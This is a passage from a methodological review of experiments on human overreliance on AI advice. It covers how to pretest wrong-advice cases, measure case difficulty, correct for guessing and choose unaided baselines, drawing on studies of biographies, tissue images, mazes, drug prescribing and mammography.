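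The main experiment had 200 participants, all native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree or similar. Each participant first classified nine of the 14 misclassified biographies without the AI. The other five appeared later with the classifier's wrong answer displayed, mixed with 14 others that the classifier had got right, so the classifier was right 73.7% of the time in this phase. The researchers drew a new random split for every participant, so about 129 people classified each of the misclassified biographies unaided and about 71 classified it with the AI. About half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had counted most for and against the classifier's answer. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was or give them feedback.

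As a check on fresh data, the researchers recalculated every difficulty score from the answers given in the labelling phase and used only the new scores in their analysis. They then fitted statistical models to three groups of biographies. The percentages below are for a typical participant and are converted from the models' coefficients.

| | Easy (3 biographies) | Medium (8) | Hard (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
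| Right without the AI | 93% | 57% | 34% |
| Chose the AI's wrong answer without the AI | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| Chose it with the AI, no explanation | 21% | 48% | 74% |
| Chose it with the AI and an explanation | 13% | 43% | 77% |

People agreed with the wrong advice much more often as the decisions got harder. Explanations reduced this agreement on easy biographies, but they helped less as difficulty increased and not at all on the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use an explanation to check an AI only when they more or less know the answer already.

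That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The effect of explanations varied significantly with difficulty across all 14 biographies (p = 0.039), but within each of the three groups, explanations made no significant difference to how far the AI raised agreement above the unaided level. Only three biographies were easy, and the statistical models accounted for differences between participants but not for peculiarities of individual biographies, so a different three might have given a different result.

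Without explanations, agreement with the classifier rose from 21% on easy biographies to 74% on hard ones. Excess agreement over the unaided rate rose only from about 17 points to 22, because so many people chose the classifier's answer to the hard biographies on their own. People still deferred more on hard decisions. Of those who would not have chosen the classifier's answer alone, about 18% followed the advice on the easy biographies and 46% on the hard ones.

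The volunteers' answers also predicted participants' answers poorly on the hard cases. Every biography had passed the screen because most volunteers, or at least the largest group of them, disagreed with the classifier. Yet on the three hard ones, unaided participants gave the classifier's wrong answer about 51% of the time on average. That answer must therefore have been the most common one for at least one of the three, which should have ruled that biography out. With only 12 volunteers, a few unusual answers can decide whether a case passes. The rule of 80% right and 5% on the AI's answer would probably have kept only the three easy biographies.

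### Tissue images with a known answer

The wrong-advice cases in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) come much closer to meeting the two-number rule. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of invented tissue. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark and some light. A majority of dark cells meant disease for half of the participants, and a majority of light cells meant disease for the other half. Everyone first had to classify at least five of six practice images correctly.

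In the first experiment, 169 psychology students then classified 60 images, ten at each of six mixtures from 80% to 20% dark. Half of the students saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each image and understood it to be an AI's recommendation. The label was right on 50 images and wrong on the ten that were 40% dark. Each of these ten images had 500 more light cells than dark ones, so anyone who looked carefully could see that the label was wrong. Vicente and Matute kept these images out of the first ten trials so that participants would have some trust in the AI before it failed.

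The students who worked without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten critical images, and those with the AI misclassified 2.21. The gap was larger in two further experiments with about 200 online participants each. People misclassified 35% of the critical images with the AI and 6% without it in the second experiment, and 37% and 7% in the first half of the third. Both groups made almost no mistakes on most of the other mixtures.

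With only two possible diagnoses, every error on a critical image agrees with the AI, even if the person would have made it without the advice. In the second experiment, 94% of unaided answers were right, so only about six of the 35 errors per 100 images are coincident errors. The other 29 or so are excess agreement.

The ten critical images all pose the same problem, however, so they test only one kind of mistake. Some participants probably followed the label on most of them while others ignored it every time. Scores in the first experiment varied widely (mean 2.21, standard deviation 3.17), which fits that pattern. The averages don't mean that a typical person followed the AI on about a quarter or a third of the images.

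In the third experiment, the two groups swapped conditions halfway through. People who had started with the AI misclassified 33% of the critical images after it was switched off, compared with 7% among people who had started without it. They had apparently picked up the AI's mistake. Estimating unaided accuracy from their answers would have made the images seem hard, so people who have already worked with an AI on the task make bad pretesters.

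Even constructed images need a pretest, because images with equally large majorities can differ in difficulty. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task with 243 participants and put the wrong advice on images that were 60% dark. Unaided participants misclassified only 4% of these. Participants with the AI misclassified 32% if they had read a warning that AI systems make mistakes and 35% if they hadn't. But the unaided group misclassified 13% of the images that were 40% dark, although the majority colour leads by the same number of cells in both. Vicente and Matute suggest that dark cells may stand out more and so seem more numerous. Putting the wrong advice on the 40% dark images instead would have roughly tripled the unaided error rate.

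### How screening goes wrong

Screening can't fix a case whose official answer is open to dispute. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, rechecked answers first marked wrong and found that two strong models had each given three valid alternatives. Some of the biographies in the 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues have a similar problem. One, labeled "teacher", describes a professor emerita of psychology and computer science who left her university to teach dharma, and the classifier's "wrong" answer was "psychologist". Another, labeled "psychologist", describes someone who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years, and the classifier answered "professor". A participant who agreed with the classifier in these cases had arguably read the biography well.

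The researchers chose this task partly because it has an objective answer, in the sense that each biography came with a recorded occupation. But a recorded answer isn't enough if the text on the screen supports another answer equally well. Papenmeier and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They knew which product the writer of each sentence had been asked to describe, but nobody could tell from "I am going to buy a new cheap one" that it was a laptop. A pretest helps expose such cases, because readers disagree with each other or settle on an answer other than the official one. When nearly all pretesters give the official answer, that answer is unlikely to be disputed, which is a good reason to screen for correctness and not only for disagreement with the AI.

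Wrong advice can also be so absurd that it gives the test away. In one version of the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, participants saw wrong labels on eight of ten sentences that every pretester had classified correctly, such as a sentence about a hood and pockets. They agreed with the labels on 21% of those ten sentences. Two of the ten labels were correct, which accounts for nearly all of that agreement, so almost nobody accepted a wrong one. (The instructions did not mention an AI, and participants may have treated the labels differently if they assumed that a person had written them.)

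A few glaring mistakes can change how people treat the rest of the advice. The participants who saw those errors estimated on average that 66% of all the labels were correct, while others who saw the same number of errors on sentences that nobody could classify reliably estimated 78%. The true figure was 73% for both groups. Someone who notices a ridiculous error may also realise what the experiment is about and start looking for more. Questions like those of Kelly and colleagues carry this risk because they were deliberately chosen to make a model's failure look shocking.

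The remedy is to look for wrong advice that has some surface appeal but that a careful reader would reject. In the easiest of the 14 biographies, the subject teaches at an elementary school, but the text also mentions two universities, a master's degree and a national certification. A hurried reader could accept "professor" even though it is clearly wrong. The tissue images are similar, because reading the label is quicker than comparing the cells. In that task, about 58% of participants with the AI in the second experiment said they had detected mistakes, as did about 81% of participants in the third. It is worth asking participants at the end whether they suspected that some advice was wrong on purpose, and checking whether the results change when those who did are excluded.

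Finally, the pretesters may differ too much from the participants. The 12 volunteers in the biography study were on average eight years younger than the main experiment's participants, and the researchers treated the volunteers' scores as preliminary partly because the two groups might differ. Most studies can easily avoid this problem by recruiting both groups from the same source. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who are cheap to recruit twice.

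Pretesting is harder for studies of professionals, because experts are scarce and a researcher may be tempted to use crowd workers instead. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors and crowd workers had similar error rates without suggestions on the questions that the AI got wrong, which suggests that this substitution sometimes does little harm. But when they saw the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of those questions and crowd workers on about 76%, so the crowd's responses to wrong advice would have been a poor guide to the tutors'. In a field that demands more specialised knowledge, the unaided answers would probably differ too. Crowd workers would misread many X-rays that any radiologist reads correctly, so a researcher who pretested on them for a study of radiologists would discard good cases. Pretesting on radiologists for a study of the general public would be worse, because the researcher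 would keep cases that most participants get wrong without AI advice.

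## Setting and measuring case difficulty

Suppose a share p of people would get a case right without the AI, and a share s of those people give up the right answer when they see wrong advice. The case then produces 100 × p × s harmful switches per 100 people. Harder cases lower p but raise s, because the people who get them right are less sure of their answers. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people switched at different confidence levels in another of their puzzle experiments, in which 27 students answered and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, students adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had given the lowest confidence rating, and 36% of the time if they had given the highest.

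Suppose 99% of people get a case right on their own and 1% of them then follow wrong advice. That is about one harmful switch per 100 people. A warning that halved the rate would prevent about one switch per 200 people, which is too small an effect for any affordable experiment to detect. If 85% are right and 30% of them follow the advice, there are about 25 switches per 100 people, which leaves plenty of room for a warning to work. If 30% are right and 70% of them follow the advice, there are 21 switches per 100 people, but most of these people were unsure of their answers, and deferring to an AI that is usually right was sensible.

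*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated users who overrelied about 2% of the time on easy tasks and up to 38% on hard ones. Relying on a poor AI for hard tasks harmed them only moderately, however, because they would also have done badly alone. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave task difficulty out when they measure whether reliance is appropriate.

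### Effort and ambiguity

A case can be hard because finding the answer takes a lot of work, or because the evidence doesn't clearly favour one answer. A large maze is hard in the first way. It has one correct exit, and anyone patient enough can find it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes for this reason. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Half of the 340 participants in the first study saw only the suggested exit, and the others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

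Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on hard ones. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that explanations helped less as their biographies became more difficult. The results probably differ because the two tasks are difficult in different ways. Following one highlighted route is much quicker than searching a 50-by-50 maze, and a route through a wall is certainly wrong. Highlighted words in an ambiguous biography don't establish the person's job.

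Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the reward for being right. In a later study, 114 participants solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they overrelied less when the bonus was larger. This suggests a way to find out in a pretest why a case is difficult. If pretesters become more accurate with more time or better pay, the case takes effort. If they don't, it is probably ambiguous or beyond their knowledge.

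Cases that take effort are usually more useful for studying overreliance, because participants can find the right answer and so catch a mistake in the advice. Deferring to the advice can still be reasonable, though. Someone who follows it rather than spend several minutes on a maze for one cent may have made a good decision.

Making a case longer doesn't always make it harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard version. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants had skimmed for keywords. At least 7 of 17 in one study's hard condition and 17 of 57 in another's mentioned skimming, scanning or searching.

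The maze results also lack a baseline for each size. Pilot participants solved 83.5% of mazes across all three sizes, but that average doesn't show how many people would have chosen the AI's wrong exit on a medium maze without seeing its advice. Some of the rise in overreliance from easy to medium mazes may therefore come from people who would have made the same error on their own. Having four exits makes this less likely, since a person who guesses picks the AI's wrong exit only a quarter of the time.

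### Measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of people who answer correctly. It also matters most here, because it shows how many people have a right answer that wrong advice could change. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams made up of people and AI systems, calls a question hard if fewer than 40% of answers are correct, medium from 40% to 70%, and easy above 70%. It rates difficulty separately for people and for AI and compares the results. People did worse than the AI by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the questions, and both did badly on another 18%.

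A question isn't necessarily a suitable wrong-advice case just because people beat the AI on it by a wide margin. If people are right 55% of the time and the AI 30%, nearly half of the participants would still get the question wrong unaided.

Zhang and colleagues used agreement among people, which is easier to collect than the share of people who answer correctly because it needs no answer key. But agreement can't replace that share, because without an answer key it doesn't show whether people are right.

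Participants can also rate difficulty or confidence themselves. Researchers need these ratings to judge whether deference was reasonable, but they are a poor substitute for accuracy. The students who pretested questions for Jones and colleagues rated their confidence at 64 out of 100 on average, although they got fewer than half of the questions right. In their first experiment, the researchers picked confident answers for discussion. Average confidence in those answers was 91%, but half of them were wrong.

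The wording of the difficulty rating matters too. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that made its errors on either the simplest or the most complex of ten diagrams. They expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, but the average amount people would then pay to use the tool hardly differed (23 cents against 25). It is unclear whether participants found the simple diagrams easy, because the difficulty question mixed the difficulty of the diagram with the person's opinion of the AI. It came with the later tasks and asked how many attempts participants would need to get each diagram out of the tool, with answers ranging up to no prompt working at all.

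Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of cases and the ability of people together. In its simplest version, each person has an ability a, each case has a difficulty d, and only the difference between them matters:

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A person whose ability equals a case's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. On a case with a difficulty of −1.4, a person of average ability (a = 0) has an 80% chance, a stronger person (a = 1) has 92%, and a weaker one (a = −1) has 60%. The same "80% case" is therefore a safe test of harmful switching for the stronger person but a doubtful one for the weaker person.

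The method is most useful when people have answered different cases. Suppose Ann gets 60% right on one set and Ben gets 80% right on another, but answers from people who tried both sets show that Ann's is 1.5 units harder. Then Ann's ability is about 1.9 on a scale where Ben's is 1.4, and she would probably get 87% of Ben's cases right. In the same way, a researcher can estimate a participant's chance of getting a case right without advice, even if the participant saw that case only with the AI's advice.

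*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) uses the theory for a less common purpose, to measure what people believe about an AI. Participants estimated how well it would do on sets of problems, and the model converted their estimates into the ability they attributed to the AI and the difficulty they thought each set posed for it. A researcher could use a similar method to find out whether people deferred because they overrated the AI.

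All this takes far more data than a small pretest supplies. With a dozen pretesters who each answer every case, the share who get a case right is about as informative and much easier to explain. The simple formula also lets accuracy fall towards zero as difficulty rises, which can't happen if people who don't know the answer guess between two options. More complex versions set a minimum accuracy to account for guessing.

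### Correcting for guesses

Some right answers are luck. If a case has m options, and everyone who doesn't know the answer picks at random, then the share who know it is:

share who know = (share correct − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

On a two-option case that 80% of people get right, only 60% know the answer. The other 40% guess, and half of them guess correctly. With five options, 80% correct would mean that 75% know the answer.

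Correcting for guessing can considerably change how difficult a task appears. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict from academic records whether university students would graduate or drop out. They chose the task after people got a little under 70% right in a pre-study, because they wanted enough mistakes by both people and the AI to analyse. Even simple models were right more than 95% of the time, so they had to script the AI's errors in one round and restrict its training in another. Online, participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time. With two options, accuracy would be the same if 31% knew the answer and everyone else guessed at random.

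Guesses matter because someone who guessed correctly has little reason to stick with that answer. In a hypothetical case, everyone who knows the answer ignores the wrong advice and everyone who doesn't know follows it.

| Out of 100 people, 80 of them right unaided | Two options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 60 | 75 |
| Guess correctly | 20 | 5 |
| Guess the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 5 |
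| Guess another wrong answer | 0 | 15 |
| Give the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 40 | 25 |
| Excess agreement | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful switches | 20 | 5 |

In the two-option experiment, the researcher would report 20 harmful switches per 100 people, although nobody who knew the answer changed it. The report would be true, since the advice did lower accuracy, but it would be wrong to conclude that the advice overrode what people knew. Researchers can reduce this problem by using more options or by requiring that a higher share of people get the case right without advice. If 95% get a two-option case right, and those who don't know the answer guess at random, then 90% know it.

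The formula is only a rough guide because few people either know the answer or guess blindly. Many lean one way or can rule out some options. The formula also fails when a case misleads people. On the hardest question in the pretest by Jones and colleagues, most people believed something false rather than guessing. Only 19% were right, so the formula gives minus 62% as the share who knew the answer.

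### Errors in small pretests

A pretest with few participants gives a poor estimate of how difficult a case is. If 10 of 12 people answer a case correctly, the observed accuracy is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 95%. Almost everyone might get the case right, or nearly half might get it wrong.

The chance that a case passes depends on its true unaided accuracy, the number of pretesters and the pass mark:

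| True unaided accuracy | All 6 of 6 correct | At least 10 of 12 correct | At least 42 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 12% | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | 26% | 56% | 31% |
| 90% | 53% | 89% | 94% |

With 12 pretesters, about one in twelve of the 60% cases passes, and one in nine of the 90% cases fails. With 50 pretesters and a pass mark set at nearly the same percentage, almost none of the 60% cases pass.

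The first column corresponds to the rule Vasconcelos and colleagues used for their mazes. Six crowd workers tried the mazes without the AI. The researchers dropped any easy maze that one of the six got wrong, and any medium or hard maze that all six got right. The rule is strict about easy mazes, but it doesn't sort the rest well. If 90% of people can solve a maze, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six pretesters will get it wrong, and the maze then qualifies as medium or hard if it is the right size.

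Selection also makes the cases that pass look easier than they are. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 candidate cases, half with a true unaided accuracy of 60% and half with 80%. She tests each on 12 people and keeps those that at least 10 get right. On average 32 pass, about four from the first group and 28 from the second. Their pretest scores average 88%, but their true accuracy averages only 77%. Every case that passed scored at least 83%, which is higher than any candidate's true accuracy, because the researcher kept only cases on which the 12 pretesters happened to do well.

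The error carries over into the results. Suppose these cases have two options, and 40% of participants give the AI's wrong answer after seeing it. If the researcher uses the pretest's unaided error rate of 12%, she calculates an excess agreement of 28 points. The correct figure is 17 points, because 23% of participants would have made the mistake without the AI. She has therefore attributed 11 points of unaided error to the AI.

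New answers from new people remove this bias, because the luck in their answers is independent of the luck that affected which cases passed the pretest. The researcher should use only the new answers as her baseline. If she drops more cases after looking at those answers, selection biases them too, and she has to collect another round of answers or accept some bias.

Conversely, puzzles picked for low scores will tend to look harder in the old data than they are for new people. When Cohen and colleagues assembled their ten difficult puzzles, the candidates included puzzles that most participants in their previous experiment had got wrong. But they measured the unaided score with a new group, so it is free of this problem.

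### Planted errors on easy puzzles

Researchers can also use easy cases to identify which people overrely. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), 147 people played a doctor treating aliens. Each alien was a logic puzzle in which participants had to work out the best medicine from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. They treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes, usually with an AI's recommendation.

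During the first ten minutes, the third puzzle and every fourth one after it was a probe, for which the researchers had the AI recommend a wrong medicine. Each participant got either easy or hard probes. Both kinds had rules of similar length and number, but the easy ones took less reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues expected easy probes to identify overreliers better, because almost anyone might rely on the AI for a hard puzzle, while only people who overrely would do so for an easy one. The results supported this (p = 0.015 after two probes). With two easy probes, and the AI's answer shown after the participant's own, they could classify people as "overreliers" or "not-overreliers" with 92% accuracy.

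The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers defined overreliers as the half of participants who most often followed imperfect advice across all the puzzles in the first ten minutes, apparently including the probes themselves. Participants took about six minutes to reach the second probe, their seventh puzzle, so in ten minutes they would have seen only a handful of imperfect recommendations, two of which were the probes used to make the prediction. The 92% is also the result for the best of four kinds of probe, each given to about 37 people. Choosing the best kind on the same data makes it look better than it is, just as selecting cases by pretest does for the cases that pass. The advantage of easy probes over hard ones is better supported, because it was predicted in advance and compares half of the participants with the other half.

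Swaroop and colleagues did not adjust their measure of overreliance for people who would have chosen the AI's answer anyway. They argue that this shouldn't matter because they were only comparing participants, and chance agreement should raise everyone's score by the same amount. They add that each puzzle had many possible answers, so a person was unlikely to choose the same wrong medicine as the AI, which picked one at random.

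The second reason holds for the probes. If a puzzle had ten medicines and people's mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a person who is right 60% of the time would match a random wrong recommendation about 4% of the time, and someone who is right 95% of the time would match it about 0.6% of the time. These rates differ between people, contrary to the first reason, but both are too small to matter.

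Neither reason works for the overreliance score itself. Some puzzles had a second-best medicine that treated fewer symptoms, and the AI recommended it about as often as it recommended a wrong one. Following that advice also counted as overreliance, but a person who works through the rules and stops early is likely to choose the second-best medicine too. In the second half of the experiment, participants classed as not-overreliers matched the AI's second-best recommendations 58% of the time and its wrong ones only 22%.

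Swaroop and colleagues take this to mean that people checked the AI's suggestion, found that it worked, and didn't look for anything better. That is plausible, but some of them would have stopped at the second-best medicine without any advice, and hasty people would do so more often than careful ones. If, say, 40% of hasty people and 10% of careful people choose it unaided, the two groups' scores on those puzzles would differ by 30 percentage points even if the AI had no influence. The experiment included puzzles without AI advice, so the researchers could have measured how often people chose the second-best medicine unaided and subtracted that rate.

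The sorting was still useful. In a second experiment with 526 people, participants classed as overreliers after two easy probes were more accurate when the system withheld its advice on puzzles where it was uncertain. Their accuracy was then 3 points above the AI's, compared with 3 points below when they always saw the advice first.

### Choosing hard cases on purpose

Cohen and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both deliberately chose difficult material. Cohen and colleagues wanted participants to have a reason to consider the AI's answers, and wanted to avoid a ceiling, where people do so well alone that their scores have no room to improve. Difficult material is the right choice for measuring how much an AI helps people with problems they can't solve. Cohen and colleagues' participants went from 24.6% correct without the AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no way of presenting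 the AI's answer was significantly better than the others.

The same puzzles are little use for measuring harm from wrong advice, because so few people answered them correctly on their own. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, so the unaided score is what we would expect if about 14% of people knew the answer and the rest guessed.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with ten difficult law-school admission questions. Participants recovered from wrong advice 27.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 47.5% of the time when they also saw its written explanation. Since everyone answered the same questions, this is reasonable evidence that the explanations helped people notice errors. But the experiment had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether the wrong advice caused most of the failures or whether participants would have made most of those errors without it.

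In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues made the last of each participant's five conversations with the AI about a question the participant had been especially unsure of, so that any persuasion would be as visible as possible. The AI always argued against the participant's answer. In the first experiment, average confidence on these questions was 21 out of 100, and 79% of participants switched to the AI's answer, compared with an average chance rate of 40%. The researchers calculated the chance rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so a participant with no confidence would switch half the time and a certain one would never switch.

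The AI was clearly persuasive, yet accuracy only fell from 51% to 47%. About half of the participants had started with the wrong answer, and the AI persuaded most of them to switch to the right one. Of those who had started with the right answer, 82% gave it up. These switches are harmful by definition, but participants' confidence was so low that many of the lost answers must have been guesses. The result shows that an AI can easily sway people who hardly have an opinion, but not that it can talk people out of what they know.

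For their third and fourth experiments, Jones and colleagues changed the last question to one that the participant had answered confidently. One of their main findings across the experiments was that the AI was better at arguing for true answers than for false ones only when participants had been very confident to begin with. If the researchers had used only questions that people were unsure about, they would have concluded that the AI was no better at arguing for true answers.

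### Image noise as a difficulty control

Researchers can directly set how hard a photograph is to classify by adding noise. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) started with 256 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. A photograph can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to very fine. The researchers shifted the position, or phase, of each wave by a random amount between −w and +w degrees. At w = 0 the picture is unchanged, and as w grows the object gradually becomes unrecognizable texture. They used eight levels of w from 0 to 170, with two photographs per category at each level.

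All 132 participants classified all 256 images, 192 with an AI's help and 64 without. Because the order was random, about 33 people judged each image unaided and about 99 judged it with one of three versions of the AI. The researchers could compare performance with and without the AI on the same images at every noise level. Participants chose from 16 options, so lucky guesses were rare.

Noise also affects the AI, but differently. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected judgments on ImageNet-16H, a set of 4,800 images made from 1,200 photographs at four noise levels. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which reuses the data, reports that people beat the image classifiers at the lowest noise level, while most of the classifiers beat people at the highest. Real AI errors on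 cases that people find easy should therefore be easiest to find at low noise.

Steyvers and colleagues show several such images. All six people who judged them were right and highly confident, while at most one of five classifiers was right. These images are excellent candidates for wrong-advice cases, but six people is a very small pretest. An image that only 80% of people can recognise has a 26% chance of being judged correctly by all six, and the set contains thousands of images, so some could pass by chance. Anyone who picks images from the set should retest them on new people.

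Each image needs its own measure of unaided accuracy, because images with the same noise level can differ in difficulty. Some photographs stay recognizable under heavy distortion because the object has a distinctive outline, while others quickly become unreadable. Noise also makes a case ambiguous rather than laborious, since people can't recover the lost detail however much time or pay they get.

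People can also tell from the blur that they might be wrong, which they can't do with a trick question. This may partly explain why participants in Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment relied on the AI almost as well as they possibly could. The researchers suggest that people know how good they are at recognising everyday objects, that rating their confidence made them think, and that they learned from seeing the correct answer after every image. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) used the same format, giving 220 people 50 blurred images from the same 16 categories and recording their answers before showing them the AI's. Participants who expected a researcher to review their use of the AI in a video call switched to its answers less often and were less accurate, so people's reliance also depends on who they expect to review it, even when difficulty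 is fixed.

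## Measuring performance without the AI

A pretest can show that a case is suitable, but the main experiment still needs its own baseline. Any error in that baseline becomes an error in the estimate of harm. Researchers can get a baseline in several ways, but each leaves something unknown or disturbs the behaviour they want to measure.

### What each baseline reveals and disturbs

| Baseline | What it reveals | What can go wrong |
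|---|---|---|
| A separate group without the AI | The share of people who get each case right, and the mistakes they make | It doesn't identify which participants would have been right |
| An unaided phase for the same people | How well each participant does alone on similar cases | Practice, fatigue and habits learned from the AI |
| Unaided trials scattered among aided ones | The same, at the same pace and level of fatigue | Habits learned from the AI, and less effort when no advice appears |
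| An initial answer before the advice | Each participant's own answer to the same case | Answering first may change how people treat the advice |
| Figures from an earlier dataset | A rough estimate at no cost | Different people, instructions or pay |

A separate unassisted group, such as the one in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments, is the cleanest choice because people who never see the AI can't be influenced by it. If researchers randomly assign who gets the AI, the two groups should be about equally able.

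An unaided phase lets researchers compare each participant's performance with and without the AI. They have to rotate the cases so that each one appears with the AI for some people and without it for others. Order is a harder problem, because people who start with the AI may keep making its mistakes after it is removed, as they did in the tissue task. Averaging the two orders in that task would have put the unaided error rate at about 20% instead of 7%. Putting the unaided phase first avoids this, but then practice and fatigue affect only the phase with the AI. A reasonable compromise is to randomise the order and check whether the results hold using only each person's first phase.

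Mixing unaided trials with aided ones, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did with a quarter of their images, spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across both. But people can still learn the AI's mistakes, and those used to advice may try less hard when they get none.

Borrowing the no-AI figure from another experiment is the riskiest option, because the figure can vary widely even when the questions are the same. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* put the same six questions about films to new participants in five experiments. Without the AI, people declined to answer 44% of the questions in one experiment and only 17% in another. The second experiment also asked people to rate their confidence after every question, which the researchers suspect encouraged guessing. In that experiment, access to the AI cut "I don't know" responses from 17% to 1%, a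 fall of 16 percentage points. With the borrowed 44% as the baseline, the reported fall would have been about 42 points.

### Prescribing with right alerts, wrong alerts and none

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested the same people with good advice, bad advice and no advice. The 120 participants were students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each used a simulated prescribing system for nine fictional patients, entering the medicines listed for each one. Every list contained one serious mistake, such as a dangerous dose or a drug that would react badly with another.

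For three patients, the system flagged only the mistake. For another three, it missed the mistake and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was not checking their work. The researchers randomly assigned patients to conditions and randomized whether each student did the unaided patients first or last.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
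|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the prescribing mistake | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

False alerts raised the students' error rate by 56.9 percentage points, about twice the 28.7 points added when the system failed to flag a real mistake. The last column alone gives the opposite ranking because it includes errors the students would have made without the system. The first column shows that, without help, they missed about half of the mistakes but rarely withheld a safe medicine.

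The gap largely disappears if we measure the fraction of right decisions lost because of the system. Without the system, students caught 50.9% of the mistakes, and they lost a net 56% of those catches when the system failed to alert them. They correctly prescribed 92.6% of the safe medicines without it, and false alerts reduced that by 61%. Students seem to have been about equally susceptible to both failures, but they had more right decisions to lose to false alerts.

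Lyell and colleagues also tested whether people rely more on alerts when patients are complicated, so some descriptions contained 17 pieces of information and others only six. They found no effect. But at baseline, without alerts, students missed 48.3% of the mistakes in the complicated descriptions and 45.8% in the simple ones, so the extra information had hardly made the task harder. The researchers acknowledge that this limits what can be concluded about complexity from the experiment.

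It is less clear that the students trusted the alerts unreasonably. The researchers told them that initial testing had shown the alerts to be highly accurate, with occasional errors, when the alerts were actually wrong for half of the patients who had them. But the researchers also told students to check every alert against an on-screen drug reference. A student who skipped the check was ignoring an instruction, even if she believed what the researchers had told her about the system.

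### Wrong advice compared with right advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) report what looks like a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

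| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read any mammograms without suggestions, so the middle column does not show their normal performance. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged making no comparison with unaided reading. The 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists is therefore the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice. If they would have been right 50% of the time alone, good suggestions added 30 points and bad ones took away 30. If they would have been right 30% of the time, good suggestions added 50 points and bad ones took away 10.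 A low figure is plausible, since they had on average five months' experience with mammograms and gave their own skill a median rating of 2 out of 10.

The differences between the rows are also hard to interpret. Very experienced radiologists did better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, perhaps because they were less inclined to follow it. But they may also have been better at rating those 12 mammograms on their own. Without an unaided score for each group, we can't separate resistance to bad advice from skill.

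Even so, a gap of 37 to 60 points is too large to dismiss. Unless the 12 mammograms happened to be much harder than the rest, the suggestions strongly influenced radiologists' decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice. He does not treat it as an estimate of the size of the effect in practice, because the AI was simulated, its error rate was unrealistically high and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The missing baseline is another reason not to use it as an estimate.

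Sánchez also describes a smaller mammography study that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts, with a break between the two readings. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the same people read the same cases under both conditions, this 32-point fall is a direct estimate of harm, which the larger experiment could not provide. However, the study had only ten readers, and its cases included an unusually high number of AI errors.

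### Before and after advice on the same X-rays

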